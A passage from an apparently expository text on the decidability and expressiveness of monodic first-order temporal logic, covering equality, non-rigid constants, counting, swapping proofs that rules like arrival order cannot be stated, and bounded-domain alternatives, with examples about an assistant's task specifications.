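This may seem to contradict Hodkinson's theorem, since both concern monodic formulas with equality. Konev and colleagues resolve the conflict in a footnote. All the cases in the negative result include the formula

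∀x∀y(P(x) ∧ P(y) → x = y)

or something similar, which means that at most one object is P. It has no guard, because P(x) and P(y) each contain only one of the variables, and two objects can both be P without standing in any relation to each other.

Introducing a predicate Pair to serve as the guard does not help. The sentence ∀x∀y(Pair(x, y) → (P(x) ∧ P(y) → x = y)) restricts only the pairs for which Pair holds, and making Pair hold for all pairs requires ∀x∀y Pair(x, y), which has no guard. The copying argument shows that no other packed sentence works either. If a structure has one unnamed object that is P, its enlarged version has infinitely many, but every packed sentence has the same truth value in both.

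The result affects requirements such as "at most one worker is on call" and "the assistant works on one request at a time". Such a requirement is still easy to express if the candidates form a fixed list with rigid names. For Anna, Ben and Carla, one writes

□∀x(OnCall(x) → x = anna ∨ x = ben ∨ x = carla)

and adds, for each pair of different people, a condition such as □¬(OnCall(anna) ∧ OnCall(ben)). Twenty people need 190 of these conditions. If anyone may join later, no such list is complete.

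"Exactly one worker holds each job" is harder still. The part that requires at least one worker, □∀x(Job(x) → ∃y Holds(y, x)), is guarded. The part that excludes a second worker is

□∀x∀y∀z(Holds(y, x) ∧ Holds(z, x) → y = z),

and y and z have no atom in common before the arrow, even though both are linked to x. In their 2025 work on non-rigid constants, Artale and colleagues recall that the guarded fragment becomes undecidable if one adds conditions of this form, even without any temporal operators.

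The two-variable fragment handles the requirement better, at least for a single moment. With counting quantifiers such as ∃⁼¹y ("exactly one y"), it can express the requirement as ∀x(Job(x) → ∃⁼¹y Holds(y, x)). Satisfiability for two-variable logic with counting is complete for NEXPTIME, the nondeterministic version of EXPTIME. If the trace length is fixed, the translation into ordinary first-order logic stays within this fragment, so "exactly one worker holds each job for the next hundred steps" belongs to a decidable class. Traces with no fixed length are harder to handle.

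### One variable and "exactly one"

Hampson and Kurucz study a temporal logic with very little counting. It has one variable, unary predicates, no constants and no equality sign. Its only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always", both of which exclude the present moment. It adds a quantifier ∃≠x, meaning "for some other object". The formula ∃x(φ ∧ ∃≠x φ) is true exactly when φ is true of at least two objects, so the logic can also express "exactly one". One of their example formulas requires every day to have its own dog, different from that of any other day. Applied to workers, the same formula requires exactly one person to be on call at each moment, and never the same person twice.

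Adding ∃≠ to the decidable one-variable logic gives the following results for satisfiability:

| Domain | Infinite traces | Finite traces |
|---|---|---|
| constant | Σ¹₁-complete | undecidable |
| decreasing | Σ¹₁-complete | undecidable |
| expanding | undecidable | decidable, but Ackermann-hard |

The proof uses counter machines instead of tiles. A counter machine has finitely many states and a few counters, each holding a natural number. At each step it can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether the counter is zero, then it moves to another state. Such machines are as powerful as ordinary computers with unlimited memory.

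A backlog of requests can serve as a counter. Let Arrived(x) and Closed(x) be permanent once they become true, and let Closed(x) imply Arrived(x). The value of the counter is the number of requests that have arrived and are not closed. With ○ for readability, the operations are:

- To add one, exactly one request newly arrives, ∃⁼¹x(¬Arrived(x) ∧ ○Arrived(x)), and no request newly closes.
- To subtract one, exactly one request newly closes, ∃⁼¹x(¬Closed(x) ∧ ○Closed(x)), and no request newly arrives.
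- To test for zero, every request that has arrived is closed, ∀x(Arrived(x) → Closed(x)), and nothing changes.

Each of the machine's counters has its own pair of predicates. Hampson and Kurucz avoid ○ by assigning each moment its own object and marking, at each moment, the object assigned to the next. A formula can then describe a complete run of the machine. Deciding whether some run visits a given state infinitely often is Σ¹₁-hard, and so is satisfiability on infinite traces with a constant domain.

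The encoding needs the words "exactly one". Without them, more than one request could arrive in a step that should add only one, and the formula would no longer represent the counter correctly. Counting has no comparable effect without time, since satisfiability for two-variable first-order logic remains in NEXPTIME when "some other object" is added.

Decreasing domains are no easier than constant ones, because a formula can prevent objects from disappearing by requiring that whenever one object survives to a later moment, every object does. No similar formula works for expanding domains. A new object can come into existence with Arrived already true of it, which enlarges the backlog without any formula detecting it. Formulas evaluated earlier do not apply to the new object, and formulas evaluated later cannot distinguish it from older ones because they cannot refer to the past.

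The encoding therefore has to tolerate errors. If we read the trace backwards, the unnoticed gains become losses, and the formula describes a machine whose counters may drop spontaneously. Whether such a "lossy" machine can reach a given state is decidable but Ackermann-hard, so the time needed can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. On infinite traces, satisfiability remains undecidable with expanding domains, but the unsatisfiable formulas become recursively enumerable. A program can then eventually confirm that a specification is contradictory, which is impossible in general with a constant domain.

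Whether there is a decision procedure for specifications like "exactly one worker is on call at every moment" therefore depends on the domain and the trace. If the task ends and new workers may join, there is one, though with no useful bound on its running time, but no decision procedure exists if the task may continue forever.

### Names and descriptions whose bearer changes

The monodic guarded fragment with equality requires rigid constants, and a small example shows why. Take the rule about Anna, but replace *anna* with a constant *approver* that may name different people at different moments:

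□∀x(Approves(x) → x = approver).

The formula is still monodic and guarded. But because *approver* can name anyone, it now means that at each moment at most one person approves, the requirement that guards were supposed to exclude.

Artale and colleagues prove that, in the one-variable fragment with equality, an algorithm can quickly translate a problem with non-rigid constants into an equivalent one with the quantifier "some other object", and vice versa. To eliminate the constants, we replace each one with a predicate that holds of a single object, such as Newest(x). To eliminate the quantifier from a statement such as "some object other than x is waiting", we introduce a constant c and require it to name a waiting object whenever there is one. We can then write "something is waiting, and if x is c, then something other than c is waiting". If x is not c, then c is the other object. Since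 different objects may be waiting at different moments, c has to be non-rigid.

The table's entries for constant and expanding domains therefore apply to specifications that contain names like "the newest request". Artale and colleagues show that they also apply to two larger monodic fragments with non-rigid constants: the two-variable fragment with counting and the guarded fragment with equality. As a result, satisfiability on finite traces with expanding domains is decidable, though Ackermann-hard, for the two-variable monodic fragment with counting, which can express "exactly one worker holds each job".

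Non-rigid constants, names that can refer to different objects at different points, are easier to handle in logics that have no unbounded sequence of moments. In logics of knowledge, □ means "the agent knows that", and a name can refer to different objects in different situations that the agent considers possible. "The assistant knows who the approver is" is written ∃x □(x = approver). For the standard logic of knowledge, S5, Artale and colleagues show that validity remains decidable with non-rigid constants in all three fragments. In the guarded fragment, validity is 2EXPTIME-complete with or without them.

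A definite description, "the x such that φ", written ιx.φ, refers to the only object that satisfies φ, or to nothing if there isn't exactly one. For example, ιx.Holds(anna, x) means "the request that Anna holds". This description is closed, meaning that it has no free variables. Artale and colleagues show that closed descriptions do not increase the complexity if the language already has non-rigid constants.

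"The worker who holds x", ιy.Holds(y, x), does have a free variable, and its effect is much greater. The formula

∀x(Job(x) → Holds(ιy.Holds(y, x), x))

is true exactly when every job has one and only one holder. In the guarded fragment, descriptions with free variables therefore bring back the conditions that already make it undecidable without time. They also make two-variable logic undecidable, for a different reason. Descriptions can occur inside other descriptions, as in "the supervisor of the worker who holds x", so a formula with two variables can refer to many more than two objects. A specification can speak freely of "the request that Anna holds", but "the worker who holds it", said of an arbitrary request, takes it outside these decidable fragments.

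### Functions

A function symbol gives another way to express that each job has exactly one holder. If holder(x) is a term, every x has exactly one holder at each moment by definition, and the specification only has to state that the holder is a worker:

□∀x(Job(x) → Worker(holder(x))).

This formula has only unary predicates and no equality, and the holder of a job may change, so it belongs to the monadic monodic fragment with non-rigid functions. Hussak proves that this fragment is EXPSPACE-complete, the same complexity as without functions.

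Without equality, the function holder cannot be used to state that a particular worker holds x, or that no worker holds two jobs. As with non-rigid names, holder(x) in ◇Ready(holder(x)) refers to whoever holds x at the later moment. A formula needs an equation to refer to the present holder at that moment.

Rigid functions are more dangerous, and some natural functions are rigid. The sender of a request, for example, never changes. The rule that every sender eventually hears back,

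□∀x(Req(x) → ◇Told(sender(x))),

contains both x and sender(x), so it falls outside Hussak's decidable case for rigid functions, which is also EXPSPACE-complete.

Treating *sender* as non-rigid still allows a partial check. Any trace that satisfies the original specification, where senders never change, also satisfies the non-rigid version. So if the procedure finds the non-rigid version unsatisfiable, the original is unsatisfiable too. If it finds a satisfying trace, the original may or may not be satisfiable, because a request's sender may change along that trace.

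## Which open-ended tasks the monodic fragment can and cannot state

A monodic formula can track any number of objects over time, but only separately. This is enough for many open-ended tasks, because an assistant that must handle every request has a separate obligation for each one. Other tasks depend on how two objects are related over time, such as which of two requests came in first or which courier has which parcel. For several of these, we can prove that no monodic formula states the task correctly.

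### Eight task patterns

The table gives eight common tasks, each written as directly as possible. The last column shows what each formula has to keep track of from one moment to the next.

| Task | Formula | Tracked through time |
|---|---|---|
| Handle every request | □∀x(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)) | single requests |
| Never handle one twice | □∀x(Done(x) → ¬○◇Done(x)) | single requests |
| Keep each object safe until its release | □∀x(Taken(x) → Safe(x) U Released(x)) | single objects |
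| Always leave some object free | □∃x Free(x) | no objects |
| Serve in order of arrival | □∀x∀y(Req(x) ∧ ○◇Req(y) → ¬(¬Done(x) U Done(y))) | pairs of requests |
| The courier who collects an item delivers it | □∀x∀y(Collects(x, y) → ◇Delivers(x, y)) | a courier and an item |
| Answer every requester about every item | □∀x∀y(Asks(x) ∧ Item(y) → ◇Told(x, y)) | a requester and an item |
| Ownership never changes | □∀x∀y(Owns(x, y) → □Owns(x, y)) | an owner and a thing |

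The first four formulas are monodic. If a request can come in again after the assistant has completed it, the first formula requires a second completion and the second rules it out, so they should be used with the earlier condition that no request comes in twice. The third formula requires an eventual release, because U requires its second argument to hold eventually. If the agent may keep an object forever, the part after the arrow should be (Safe(x) U Released(x)) ∨ □Safe(x).

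The fourth formula lets a different object be free at each moment. To keep at least two free, one can introduce a new predicate A and write

□(∃x(Free(x) ∧ A(x)) ∧ ∃x(Free(x) ∧ ¬A(x))),

since an object with A and an object without it cannot be the same. "At least two" is therefore easy to require even without equality, unlike "at most one".

The fifth formula assumes that each request comes in once. The part ¬Done(x) U Done(y) means that the assistant completes y without having completed x first, and the formula forbids this whenever x came in before y. The eighth formula allows new ownership to begin but never allows ownership to end.

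The last column corresponds to what the automata of Geatti and colleagues store in their states. For □∃x Free(x), propositions are enough, so the automaton is an ordinary finite automaton. The first three tasks need unary predicates, such as the set of requests the assistant still has to complete. The last four need binary predicates, such as which courier still has to deliver which item.

However, this classification applies to formulas, and a non-monodic formula may be equivalent to a monodic one. To show that a task lies outside the fragment, we have to prove that no monodic formula expresses it.

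### Swapping two futures

The proof for arrival order is derived from the definitions and does not come from a paper, but it builds on Geatti and colleagues' observation that objects satisfying the same unary predicates are indistinguishable.

Suppose some monodic sentence φ expresses arrival order. An object's type at a moment is the set of one-variable formulas from φ that are true of it at that moment, so there are only finitely many types. Let n be larger than the number of types plus the number of constants in φ, and consider a trace with n requests r₁, …, rₙ. Request rᵢ arrives at moment i, and the assistant completes it at moment n + i. The requests are completed in the order they arrived, so φ is true on this trace.

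At moment n + 1 all the requests have come in, and the assistant has completed none of them before then. Because n is so large, two of them, rᵢ and rⱼ with i < j, have the same type at that moment and no constant names either one. Consider a second trace that agrees with the first up to moment n but swaps rᵢ and rⱼ from moment n + 1 on, so that whatever is true of one in the first trace is true of the other in the second. The assistant then completes rⱼ at moment n + i and rᵢ at moment n + j, which breaks the rule because rᵢ came in first.

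But φ has the same truth value on both traces. To see this, work backwards:

- From moment n + 1 on, the second trace is the first with two objects renamed. A formula is true of rᵢ there exactly when it was true of rⱼ in the first trace, and vice versa.
- At moment n, the two traces have the same state. A temporal subformula with one free variable depends only on this state, on other subformulas at moment n, and on which formulas are true of the same object at moment n + 1. For rᵢ, these are now the formulas that used to be true of rⱼ. The two objects had the same type, so nothing has changed.
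- Every temporal subformula therefore keeps its truth value at moment n for every object. Connectives and quantifiers combine these values with an unchanged state, so every other subformula keeps its value too.
- The same reasoning applies at moments n − 1, n − 2 and so on, down to moment 0, where φ itself keeps its value.

So φ is true on a trace that breaks the rule, which means it does not express arrival order. If φ has ten one-variable subformulas and no constants, there are at most 1,024 types, so 1,025 requests are enough for a counterexample.

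In its second step, the proof depends on φ being monodic. Swapping the futures of rᵢ and rⱼ changes the truth value of ¬Done(x) U Done(y) for that pair, even though each object by itself looks the same as before. Types hold no information about pairs, and the decision procedure also relies on this when it turns a quasimodel into a trace.

The argument covers both finite and infinite traces. It also holds whether or not the domain can grow, since all the requests can exist from the start. Adding equality does not change the result, because the swap is one-to-one and leaves every count the same. Adding operators that refer to the past does not change it either. The types can then record, for example, that a request came in three moments ago, but there are still only finitely many types.

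Adding helper predicates, as in the formula that keeps two objects free, does not make the rule expressible. This would require only the weaker condition that a trace obeys the rule exactly when some choice of helpers makes φ true, but the earlier argument still works. If we start with the orderly trace and suitable helpers, count types in the larger vocabulary, and swap two requests along with their helpers, φ stays true but the order is wrong. For the same reason, φ cannot state that the newest request is served first, or any other rule that fixes the order of service by the order of arrival.

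Arrival order can be a problem even without the monodic restriction. Koymans (1989), in *Specifying message passing systems requires extending temporal logic*, proves that first-order temporal logic with future and past operators cannot express asynchronous message passing, because a formula cannot match each delivered message to a unique message that the system accepted. If the same text comes in twice and goes out twice, nothing in the states connects a particular delivery to a particular arrival. Koymans then adds an axiom that accepted messages can be uniquely identified, which makes both "first in, first out" and "last in, first out" expressible.

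Likewise, if no request to the assistant comes in twice, the fifth formula in the table correctly states arrival order in full FO-LTL. The trace in the proof above satisfies this condition, so unique identities are not enough to let a monodic formula state arrival order.

### Couriers, answers and owners

It is easier to show that the monodic fragment cannot state the courier rule. Suppose two couriers each collect a different item at moment 0 and deliver it at moment 1, and that the couriers are otherwise alike, as are the items. Exchanging both the couriers and the items from moment 1 on would leave the trace unchanged, so the two couriers have the same type at moment 1. If only the couriers are exchanged from that moment on, each delivers the item that the other collected. This breaks the rule, but by the argument above, every monodic sentence that names neither courier keeps its truth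 value.

Two couriers are enough for this counterexample, whereas the one for arrival order needed more requests than there are types. Two are no longer enough if the formula can use helper predicates. A helper could be true of only the first courier and the first item, and the formula could then require that the two stay together. With k helpers, a formula can mark up to 2ᵏ couriers this way. To show that a formula with helpers or constants fails to state the rule, we therefore use n couriers, where n is again larger than the number of types plus the number of constants. Two couriers not named by constants then share a type at moment 1, and exchanging them breaks the rule as before.

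For the rule about requesters and items, suppose that n requesters ask about n items at moment 0. At moment 1 the assistant tells each requester about all the items except one, which is different for each requester, and at moment 2 it tells each requester about the item they missed. If two requesters of the same type swap places from moment 2 on, each hears about one item twice and never hears about the one they missed. For ownership, suppose that n people each own one thing forever. If two of them swap places from moment 1 on, two things change owners.

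So none of the last four tasks has a monodic form, even with helper predicates. Each can be partly repaired, but every repair has a drawback.

### Replacing one variable with a list of names

The proofs avoid objects that have names, because a rigid constant must refer to the same object before and after the exchange. Naming the objects on one side of a relation therefore blocks the argument. If the couriers are Anna, Ben and Carla, the rule becomes three formulas:

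- □∀y(Collects(anna, y) → ◇Delivers(anna, y))
- □∀y(Collects(ben, y) → ◇Delivers(ben, y))
- □∀y(Collects(carla, y) → ◇Delivers(carla, y))

All three are monodic, and the number of items is still unlimited. A guarded condition with equality can ensure that the list is complete:

□∀x∀y(Collects(x, y) → x = anna ∨ x = ben ∨ x = carla).

With this condition, the specification is equivalent to the original rule and stays in a decidable fragment.

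The best variable to expand is one whose objects form a short, closed list. For ownership, that may be the owners. For the rule about requesters, it is more likely to be the items. A catalogue of 20 products requires 20 formulas of the form □∀x(Asks(x) → ◇Told(x, product₇)), one for each product, and any number of customers may ask. Arrival order has no suitable variable, since both variables range over requests, and new requests keep arriving. A formula can still give a particular request priority by naming it, for example by requiring the assistant to complete it before all the others.

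The decision procedure works with sets of types, so the computation it needs rises quickly as the list grows. Each courier's rule allows an item five types, as the assistant's rule does for a request, so k couriers allow up to 5ᵏ types, or almost ten million for ten couriers. The names must also be rigid, both for decidability and so that each name always refers to the same courier. If *driver* were a non-rigid constant, then in Delivers(driver, y) it would refer to whoever is driving on the day of delivery, who may not be the person who collected the item.

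### Treating each pair as one object

Software often handles the courier problem with a job number. When Anna collects a parcel, the system creates a job, and the job remains open until someone records its delivery. In the logic, a job is an object j, and the rule becomes

□∀j(Collected(j) → ◇Delivered(j)).

This has the same form as "handle every request", so it is monodic. It allows any number of couriers and items without listing their names.

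What the formula has lost is the connection between a job and its members. We can try to restore it with two relations, By(j, x) for "x is the courier on job j" and Of(j, y) for "y is the item in job j", and these conditions:

- □∀j∀x∀y(Collected(j) ∧ By(j, x) ∧ Of(j, y) → Collects(x, y))
- □∀j∀x∀y(Delivered(j) ∧ By(j, x) ∧ Of(j, y) → Delivers(x, y))

Both are monodic, since By and Of matter at only one moment at a time. But By can change from one moment to the next. All the conditions still hold if job 1 belongs to Anna when she collects the parcel and to Ben when he delivers it. Exchanging two couriers has the same effect as before, except that it now changes By instead of directly separating a courier from an item.

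The missing condition is that By and Of never change. Written as □∀j∀x(By(j, x) → □By(j, x)), it has the same form as the ownership rule, so the repair has turned one non-monodic rule into another. The alternative is to declare By and Of rigid. Then the specification does capture the courier rule, but decidability is lost. The formula

∃j(By(j, x) ∧ Of(j, y))

is now a relation between x and y that never changes, and with enough jobs it can be any such relation. It can therefore take the place of a rigid R in the encoding of recurrent tilings, which makes satisfiability Σ¹₁-hard.

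A rigid relation would also make arrival order expressible. Let Earlier(x, y) be a rigid order on requests, such as the order of their ticket numbers, and let Pending(x) be true from the arrival of x until its completion. It is then enough to require that requests arrive in this order and that □∀x∀y(Earlier(x, y) ∧ Pending(x) → ¬Done(y)) holds. This formula compares two requests, but only at the present moment.

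Konev, Wolter and Zakharyaschev use such an order to describe machines that have finitely many control states and a channel, which is an unbounded queue of messages. Objects represent places in the queue, a rigid linear order arranges them, and unary predicates indicate which message is in each place. If the channel never loses a message, it is undecidable whether such a machine can reach a given control state. If the domain is finite at every moment but may keep growing, the formulas can only enforce a channel that may lose messages.

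Channels give a second proof that no monodic formula in the decidable fragments captures arrival order, at least in a strict version where requests that arrive together must also be completed together. The proof represents a channel machine using requests that each carry a fixed letter. The machine writes a letter when a request with that letter arrives, and reads a letter when the assistant completes a request with that letter. Everything except the order of service can be stated in monodic formulas with only unary predicates. If such a formula could also enforce the order, the decision procedure for that fragment would determine whether a channel machine reaches a given state, which no algorithm can do. The same argument applies beyond the monodic fragment, because no decidable language that can express these unary conditions can also express strict arrival order.

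Job numbers are still useful when the rest of the specification never has to mention the members of a pair. The formula then relies on the program that issues the numbers to keep each job with the right courier. Attributes with a few fixed values can be copied onto the job, which combines job numbers with a short list of names. For instance, if each courier works in one of four regions, four unary predicates on jobs can record the region. The condition □∀j(North(j) → □North(j)) ensures that a northern job remains northern, and similar conditions cover the other regions.

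### Weakening the rule

Instead of encoding the original rule in another way, one can settle for a similar rule that is monodic. For the courier, there are two natural candidates:

- □∀y(∃x Collects(x, y) → ◇∃x Delivers(x, y)), so someone delivers every item that anyone collects, and
- □∀x(∃y Collects(x, y) → ◇∃y Delivers(x, y)), so every courier who collects something delivers something.

The original rule implies both, but the two together do not imply the original rule, because both are true when two couriers deliver each other's parcels. Whether this matters depends on the reason for the rule. The first is enough if the customer only wants the parcel, but neither is enough if the courier has signed for it.

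A requirement can also be weakened in the way the reviewer formula from Artale and colleagues suggests. That formula uses the relation between reviewers and submissions only at a single moment and afterwards follows the submission alone. Similarly, □∀x∀y(Delivers(x, y) → Carries(x, y)) requires that whoever delivers an item is carrying it at the time. This excludes false claims of delivery, but not handovers on the way. A further monodic rule, □¬∃x∃y HandsOver(x, y), could forbid handovers as events, and a similar rule could forbid transfers of ownership. However, no monodic formula can require every change in Carries to go with a recorded handover, so the rule against handovers doesn't exclude those that go unrecorded.

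Arrival order has a weaker version that is still quite strong. The assistant works in rounds. At the start of a round, it marks all pending requests, then completes only marked ones until none are left, and then starts the next round. Let Left(x) abbreviate Marked(x) ∧ ¬Done(x), and let Pending(x) be true from arrival up to and including the moment of completion. On infinite traces, the conditions are

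- ∀x(Marked(x) ↔ Pending(x)),
- □∀x(Done(x) → Marked(x)),
- □(∃x Left(x) → ∀x(○Marked(x) ↔ Left(x))), and
- □(¬∃x Left(x) → ∀x(○Marked(x) ↔ ○Pending(x))).

These conditions are all monodic. A request can be overtaken only by others marked at the same time, and later arrivals must wait for the next round. This rules out the worst failure of an assistant that always picks the easiest request, provided that another rule makes it finish each round. The conditions are weaker than requiring strict order of arrival, since an assistant that serves in that order also satisfies them.

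The fragment can also state exact order if the number of waiting groups has a fixed limit. The formula uses k helper predicates for positions in the queue. Requests that arrive together take the same position, all requests move up when the first position is empty, and the assistant may complete only requests in the first position. By the swapping argument, a limit is unavoidable because a formula with k positions can distinguish only k groups, so with more groups there must be two requests from different groups that it cannot tell apart.

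Some monodic rules are stronger than the original instead of weaker. For the rule about requesters and items, one can require a moment at which the assistant tells the requester everything at once:

□∀x(Asks(x) → ◇∀y(Item(y) → Told(x, y))).

If an item always remains an item, this implies the original rule, which also allows answers in instalments. A fixed turnaround time can similarly guarantee arrival order. If the assistant completes every request exactly two moments after it arrives and never completes one twice, it completes requests in the order they arrived. This rule is monodic, but it forces the assistant to complete ten requests at once if ten arrive together.

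If a specification is unsatisfiable even with a weaker rule, the original specification is unsatisfiable too. But a trace that satisfies the weaker version may still violate the original, so it doesn't show that the original is satisfiable. An assistant that obeys a stronger rule also obeys the original rule, but one that violates the stronger rule may still obey the original.

### Whether the fragment is enough

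People who have specified protocols in the fragment tend to find it sufficient. *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* calls the limit of one free variable "clearly restrictive" but applies the fragment to networks with any number of identical processes. Each process is an object, and unary predicates give its control state and current action. Processes can idle for any length of time, so they need not run in sync, and messages may arrive late.

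The protocols communicate by broadcast, and the rule that every message reaches every process is

□(∃y Sends(y) → ∀x ◇Receives(x)),

with separate predicates for each kind of message. In the main example, every process starts with a bit, broadcasts it, and adopts the smallest value it has seen as its output. The requirement is that all processes eventually have the same output, ◇(∀x Zero(x) ∨ ∀x One(x)), where Zero(x) and One(x) give the output of process x. A temporal model with n objects corresponds to a run of n processes, so a proof from these formulas covers networks of every size.

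This works because the protocol doesn't depend on who sent a bit. Two processes that broadcast zero have the same effect, so the specification can treat "a zero is on its way" as a single proposition. The one complication is that a version in which processes may crash is correct only if finitely many of them do, while the temporal formulas, unlike the networks, allow infinitely many objects. This version can be proved correct by replacing the delivery rule with □(∃y Sends(y) → ◇∀x Received(x)), which requires a moment by which every process has received the message. The replacement moves ∀x inside ◇, and both rules are monodic.

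Konev, Wolter and Zakharyaschev consider the monodic fragment too restrictive for many of the applications that motivate the logic, because a monodic formula controls how the properties of objects change but lets relations between objects change arbitrarily. Their examples are knowledge bases that change over time, hybrid systems (which combine discrete steps with continuous change) and infinite-state systems. In these, they write, "we do need to control binary relations", for instance to ensure that some never change or can only grow. The ownership rule in the table is a requirement of this kind.

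The two assessments, from papers that Boris Konev co-wrote, can be reconciled because they concern different systems. In a broadcast protocol, a message has no particular addressee and its sender doesn't matter, so the specification never has to keep track of a pair of objects over time. A knowledge base consists largely of pairs, such as who works for whom and which part belongs to which machine, and many of these must persist.

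A better fragment is unlikely to fully support both rigid relations and rules about all objects. The decidable logics that keep a rigid relation let formulas move from one object to another only along that relation. They can state a rule about everything Anna owns, but they cannot state rules about everything there is, which are the reason for using quantifiers in open-ended tasks.

The monodic fragment seems adequate for an assistant that works alone, because Req(x) and Done(x) need only one argument when the second party is always the assistant. With two assistants, the rule "whoever accepts a request completes it" has the same form as the courier rule, but it can be made monodic by stating it separately for each assistant by name. If assistants can start other assistants, there is no fixed list of names, so the rule has no exact monodic form.

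## Keeping full quantification by bounding the system

The monodic fragment restricts the formula but lets the system have any number of objects and run for any length of time. One can instead restrict the system, for example by requiring every trace to end or by allowing only a few objects at once, and let the formula track pairs of objects. Arrival order and the courier rule, which no monodic formula can express, then become usable again, though usually for fewer traces than their author intended.

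### Traces that end

Requiring the trace to end does not by itself give full FO-LTL with equality a complete proof system. The conditions that force a finite domain by letting objects become Seen one at a time also work on finite traces, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem still rules out such a system.

Finite traces also don't make satisfiability easier to check for monodic formulas, since it stays EXPSPACE-complete for the two-variable monodic and the monadic monodic fragments. To prove hardness, Artale and colleagues adapt the corridor tiling by placing one tile at each moment and using the last moment of the trace to mark the end of the corridor. The proof uses only one variable and unary predicates, with no constants.

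Restricting to finite traces does limit how long a trace needs to be. Suppose a quasimodel has the same set of types at moments 5 and 9. We can delete moments 6 to 9 and join each run that reaches a type at moment 5 to a run that leaves the same type at moment 9. After enough deletions, no set occurs twice. A satisfiable formula of length n in these fragments therefore has a satisfying trace with at most 2^(2ⁿ) moments.

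That limit is far too large to be practical, but the specifier can choose a smaller one. If the trace may have at most k moments, with k written in binary, satisfiability for the same fragments becomes NEXPTIME-complete. A program can then guess the whole sequence of sets, and a run through each type at each moment, and write it all down in exponential space. Without the limit, the sequence can be doubly exponentially long, and the program can keep only a small part of it in memory. The complexity falls further, to EXPTIME, for a temporal version of ALC, a description logic for ontologies, if its general rules must hold at every moment.

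The number of objects is also limited. If a formula has T types, an object's history over k moments is one of at most Tᵏ sequences, and Artale and colleagues show that Tᵏ · 2ᵀ objects are enough. This bound is doubly exponential in the length of the formula and in the number of digits of k. For the assistant's rule, with five types and ten moments, the bound is about 312 million objects, although a single object can satisfy the rule. If no k is given, using the general limit of 2^(2ⁿ) moments makes the bound triply exponential. The bound is always finite, so a formula in these fragments that needs an infinite domain has no satisfying finite trace.

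Once the trace length k is fixed, the formula no longer has to be monodic. The arrival-order and courier rules each use only two variables, and satisfiability for two-variable formulas is decidable on traces of fixed length. Both rules can therefore stay as written for a trace of 100 moments, with any number of requests, couriers and items.

If formulas must be monodic, limiting the number of moments helps with only one of the two rules. A trace with k moments has at most k groups of requests that arrive together, so the monodic queue with k positions can express arrival order exactly. The limit doesn't help with the courier rule, because that rule's counterexample needs only two moments and the number of couriers is still unlimited.

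Results about finite traces do not always carry over to an assistant that runs indefinitely. Artale and colleagues prove that they do for formulas whose only temporal operators are U and its dual, where both operators include the present moment. If a finite trace satisfies such a formula, so does the infinite trace that repeats its last state forever. The courier rule has this form. The arrival-order rule contains ○, and repeating the last state can break it. If two requests arrive together in the last state, each also arrives after the other in the repeated states.

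The opposite direction fails even without ○. Suppose every worker is either on shift or off shift, never both, and every shift and every break eventually ends. An infinite trace can satisfy this if workers alternate forever, but no finite trace can, because the shift or break a worker is on at the last moment never ends.

### A fixed number of objects

Another option is to leave time infinite and limit the number of objects. Kuperberg and colleagues study the problem of deciding, for a given formula and number n, whether some trace with at most n objects satisfies the formula. For FO-LTL the problem is PSPACE-complete or EXPSPACE-complete, depending on how the input is encoded.

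The difference comes from the length of the unfolded LTL formula, which is proportional to |φ| · nʳ for quantifiers nested r deep. If r is bounded and the input lists the n objects one by one, this length is polynomial, and the problem needs at most polynomial memory, as in LTL. If n is written in binary or quantifiers may nest to any depth, the unfolded formula can be exponentially long.

Neither of our rules has to change. Each has two nested quantifiers, so 20 requests give 400 copies of the arrival-order condition, and five couriers with 20 items give 100 copies of the courier condition if couriers and items have separate domains. But a trace with 21 objects might satisfy a specification that no trace with 20 satisfies. A finite domain also restricts infinite traces, because requests must eventually stop if none comes in twice.

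Limiting the number of objects doesn't change which specifications are satisfiable if we can prove that every satisfiable specification of the relevant form has a small satisfying domain. In earlier work, Kuperberg and colleagues proved this for formulas whose existential quantifiers occur only at the front. We can discard every object except those that the leading quantifiers and constants pick out, because a statement about all objects remains true of the ones that are left. The arrival-order and courier rules contain only universal quantifiers, so the result applies to them, even though neither has a monodic form.

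This makes some proofs about unlimited numbers of requests surprisingly easy. Take the claim that a fixed turnaround time guarantees arrival order. The premises are

- □∀x(Req(x) → ○○Done(x)), and
- □∀x(Done(x) → ¬○◇Done(x)).

A counterexample would satisfy both premises and also

∃x∃y ◇(Req(x) ∧ ○◇Req(y) ∧ (¬Done(x) U Done(y))).

A constant domain allows the two existential quantifiers to stand in front of ◇, as they do in this formula, so two objects are enough. If an ordinary LTL solver finds no counterexample with two requests, the claim holds for any number of them, including infinitely many.

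The same theorem gives no bound for □∀y(Item(y) → ◇∃x Collects(x, y)), the requirement that each item eventually be collected by someone. One courier could collect everything, but the theorem doesn't apply because the existential quantifier comes after □ and ∀y. Specifications of open-ended tasks often contain a requirement like this, or one like □◇∃x Req(x), which does require infinitely many objects when combined with the ban on repeated requests.

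Peyras, Brunel and Chemouil (2019) consider the previously known decidable fragments too restricted for practical use. In *A Bounded Domain Property for an Expressive Fragment of First-Order Linear Temporal Logic*, they describe several larger fragments, of increasing scope, in which every satisfiable formula still has a model with a finite, bounded domain. Satisfiability then reduces to satisfiability in LTL. Their case study shows both the uses and the limitations of the approach. No fragment with this property can include a formula requiring that new objects keep arriving forever and that none arrives twice.

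### Unlimited objects, few at a time

A warehouse may handle a million items over its lifetime but never hold more than a hundred at once. Limiting the number of objects present at any one time suits such a system better than limiting the total number.

*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) develops this idea in the situation calculus, a first-order language for describing actions and their effects. A theory in this language specifies when an agent can perform each action and how each action changes the *fluents*, the predicates whose truth can vary. The theory is bounded by b if, in every situation the agent can reach, fewer than b tuples of objects satisfy each fluent. The domain of objects remains infinite.

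In their main example, a robot moves items between k storage locations and a shipping dock. A new item can arrive only when the dock is empty, and the robot can move an item only to an empty location. The warehouse therefore never holds more than k + 1 items, although any number can pass through it.

Not every system has such a natural limit, and De Giacomo and colleagues describe several ways to obtain one:

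- The theory can block any action that would exceed the bound. A phone, for instance, refuses to take another photo when its memory is full.
- Every action can remove at least as many tuples from a fluent as it adds.
- Facts can expire after a fixed number of steps unless something renews them, much as people forget what they never use.

They also show how to check whether an arbitrary theory with a bounded initial situation stays within its bound. Blocking is the simplest method, but it can leave the agent stuck if no action ever frees up space. Blocking also weakens the assistant's promise, because an assistant that refuses new requests while b are pending can promise to handle every request it accepts, but not every request people make.

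#### Reusing names

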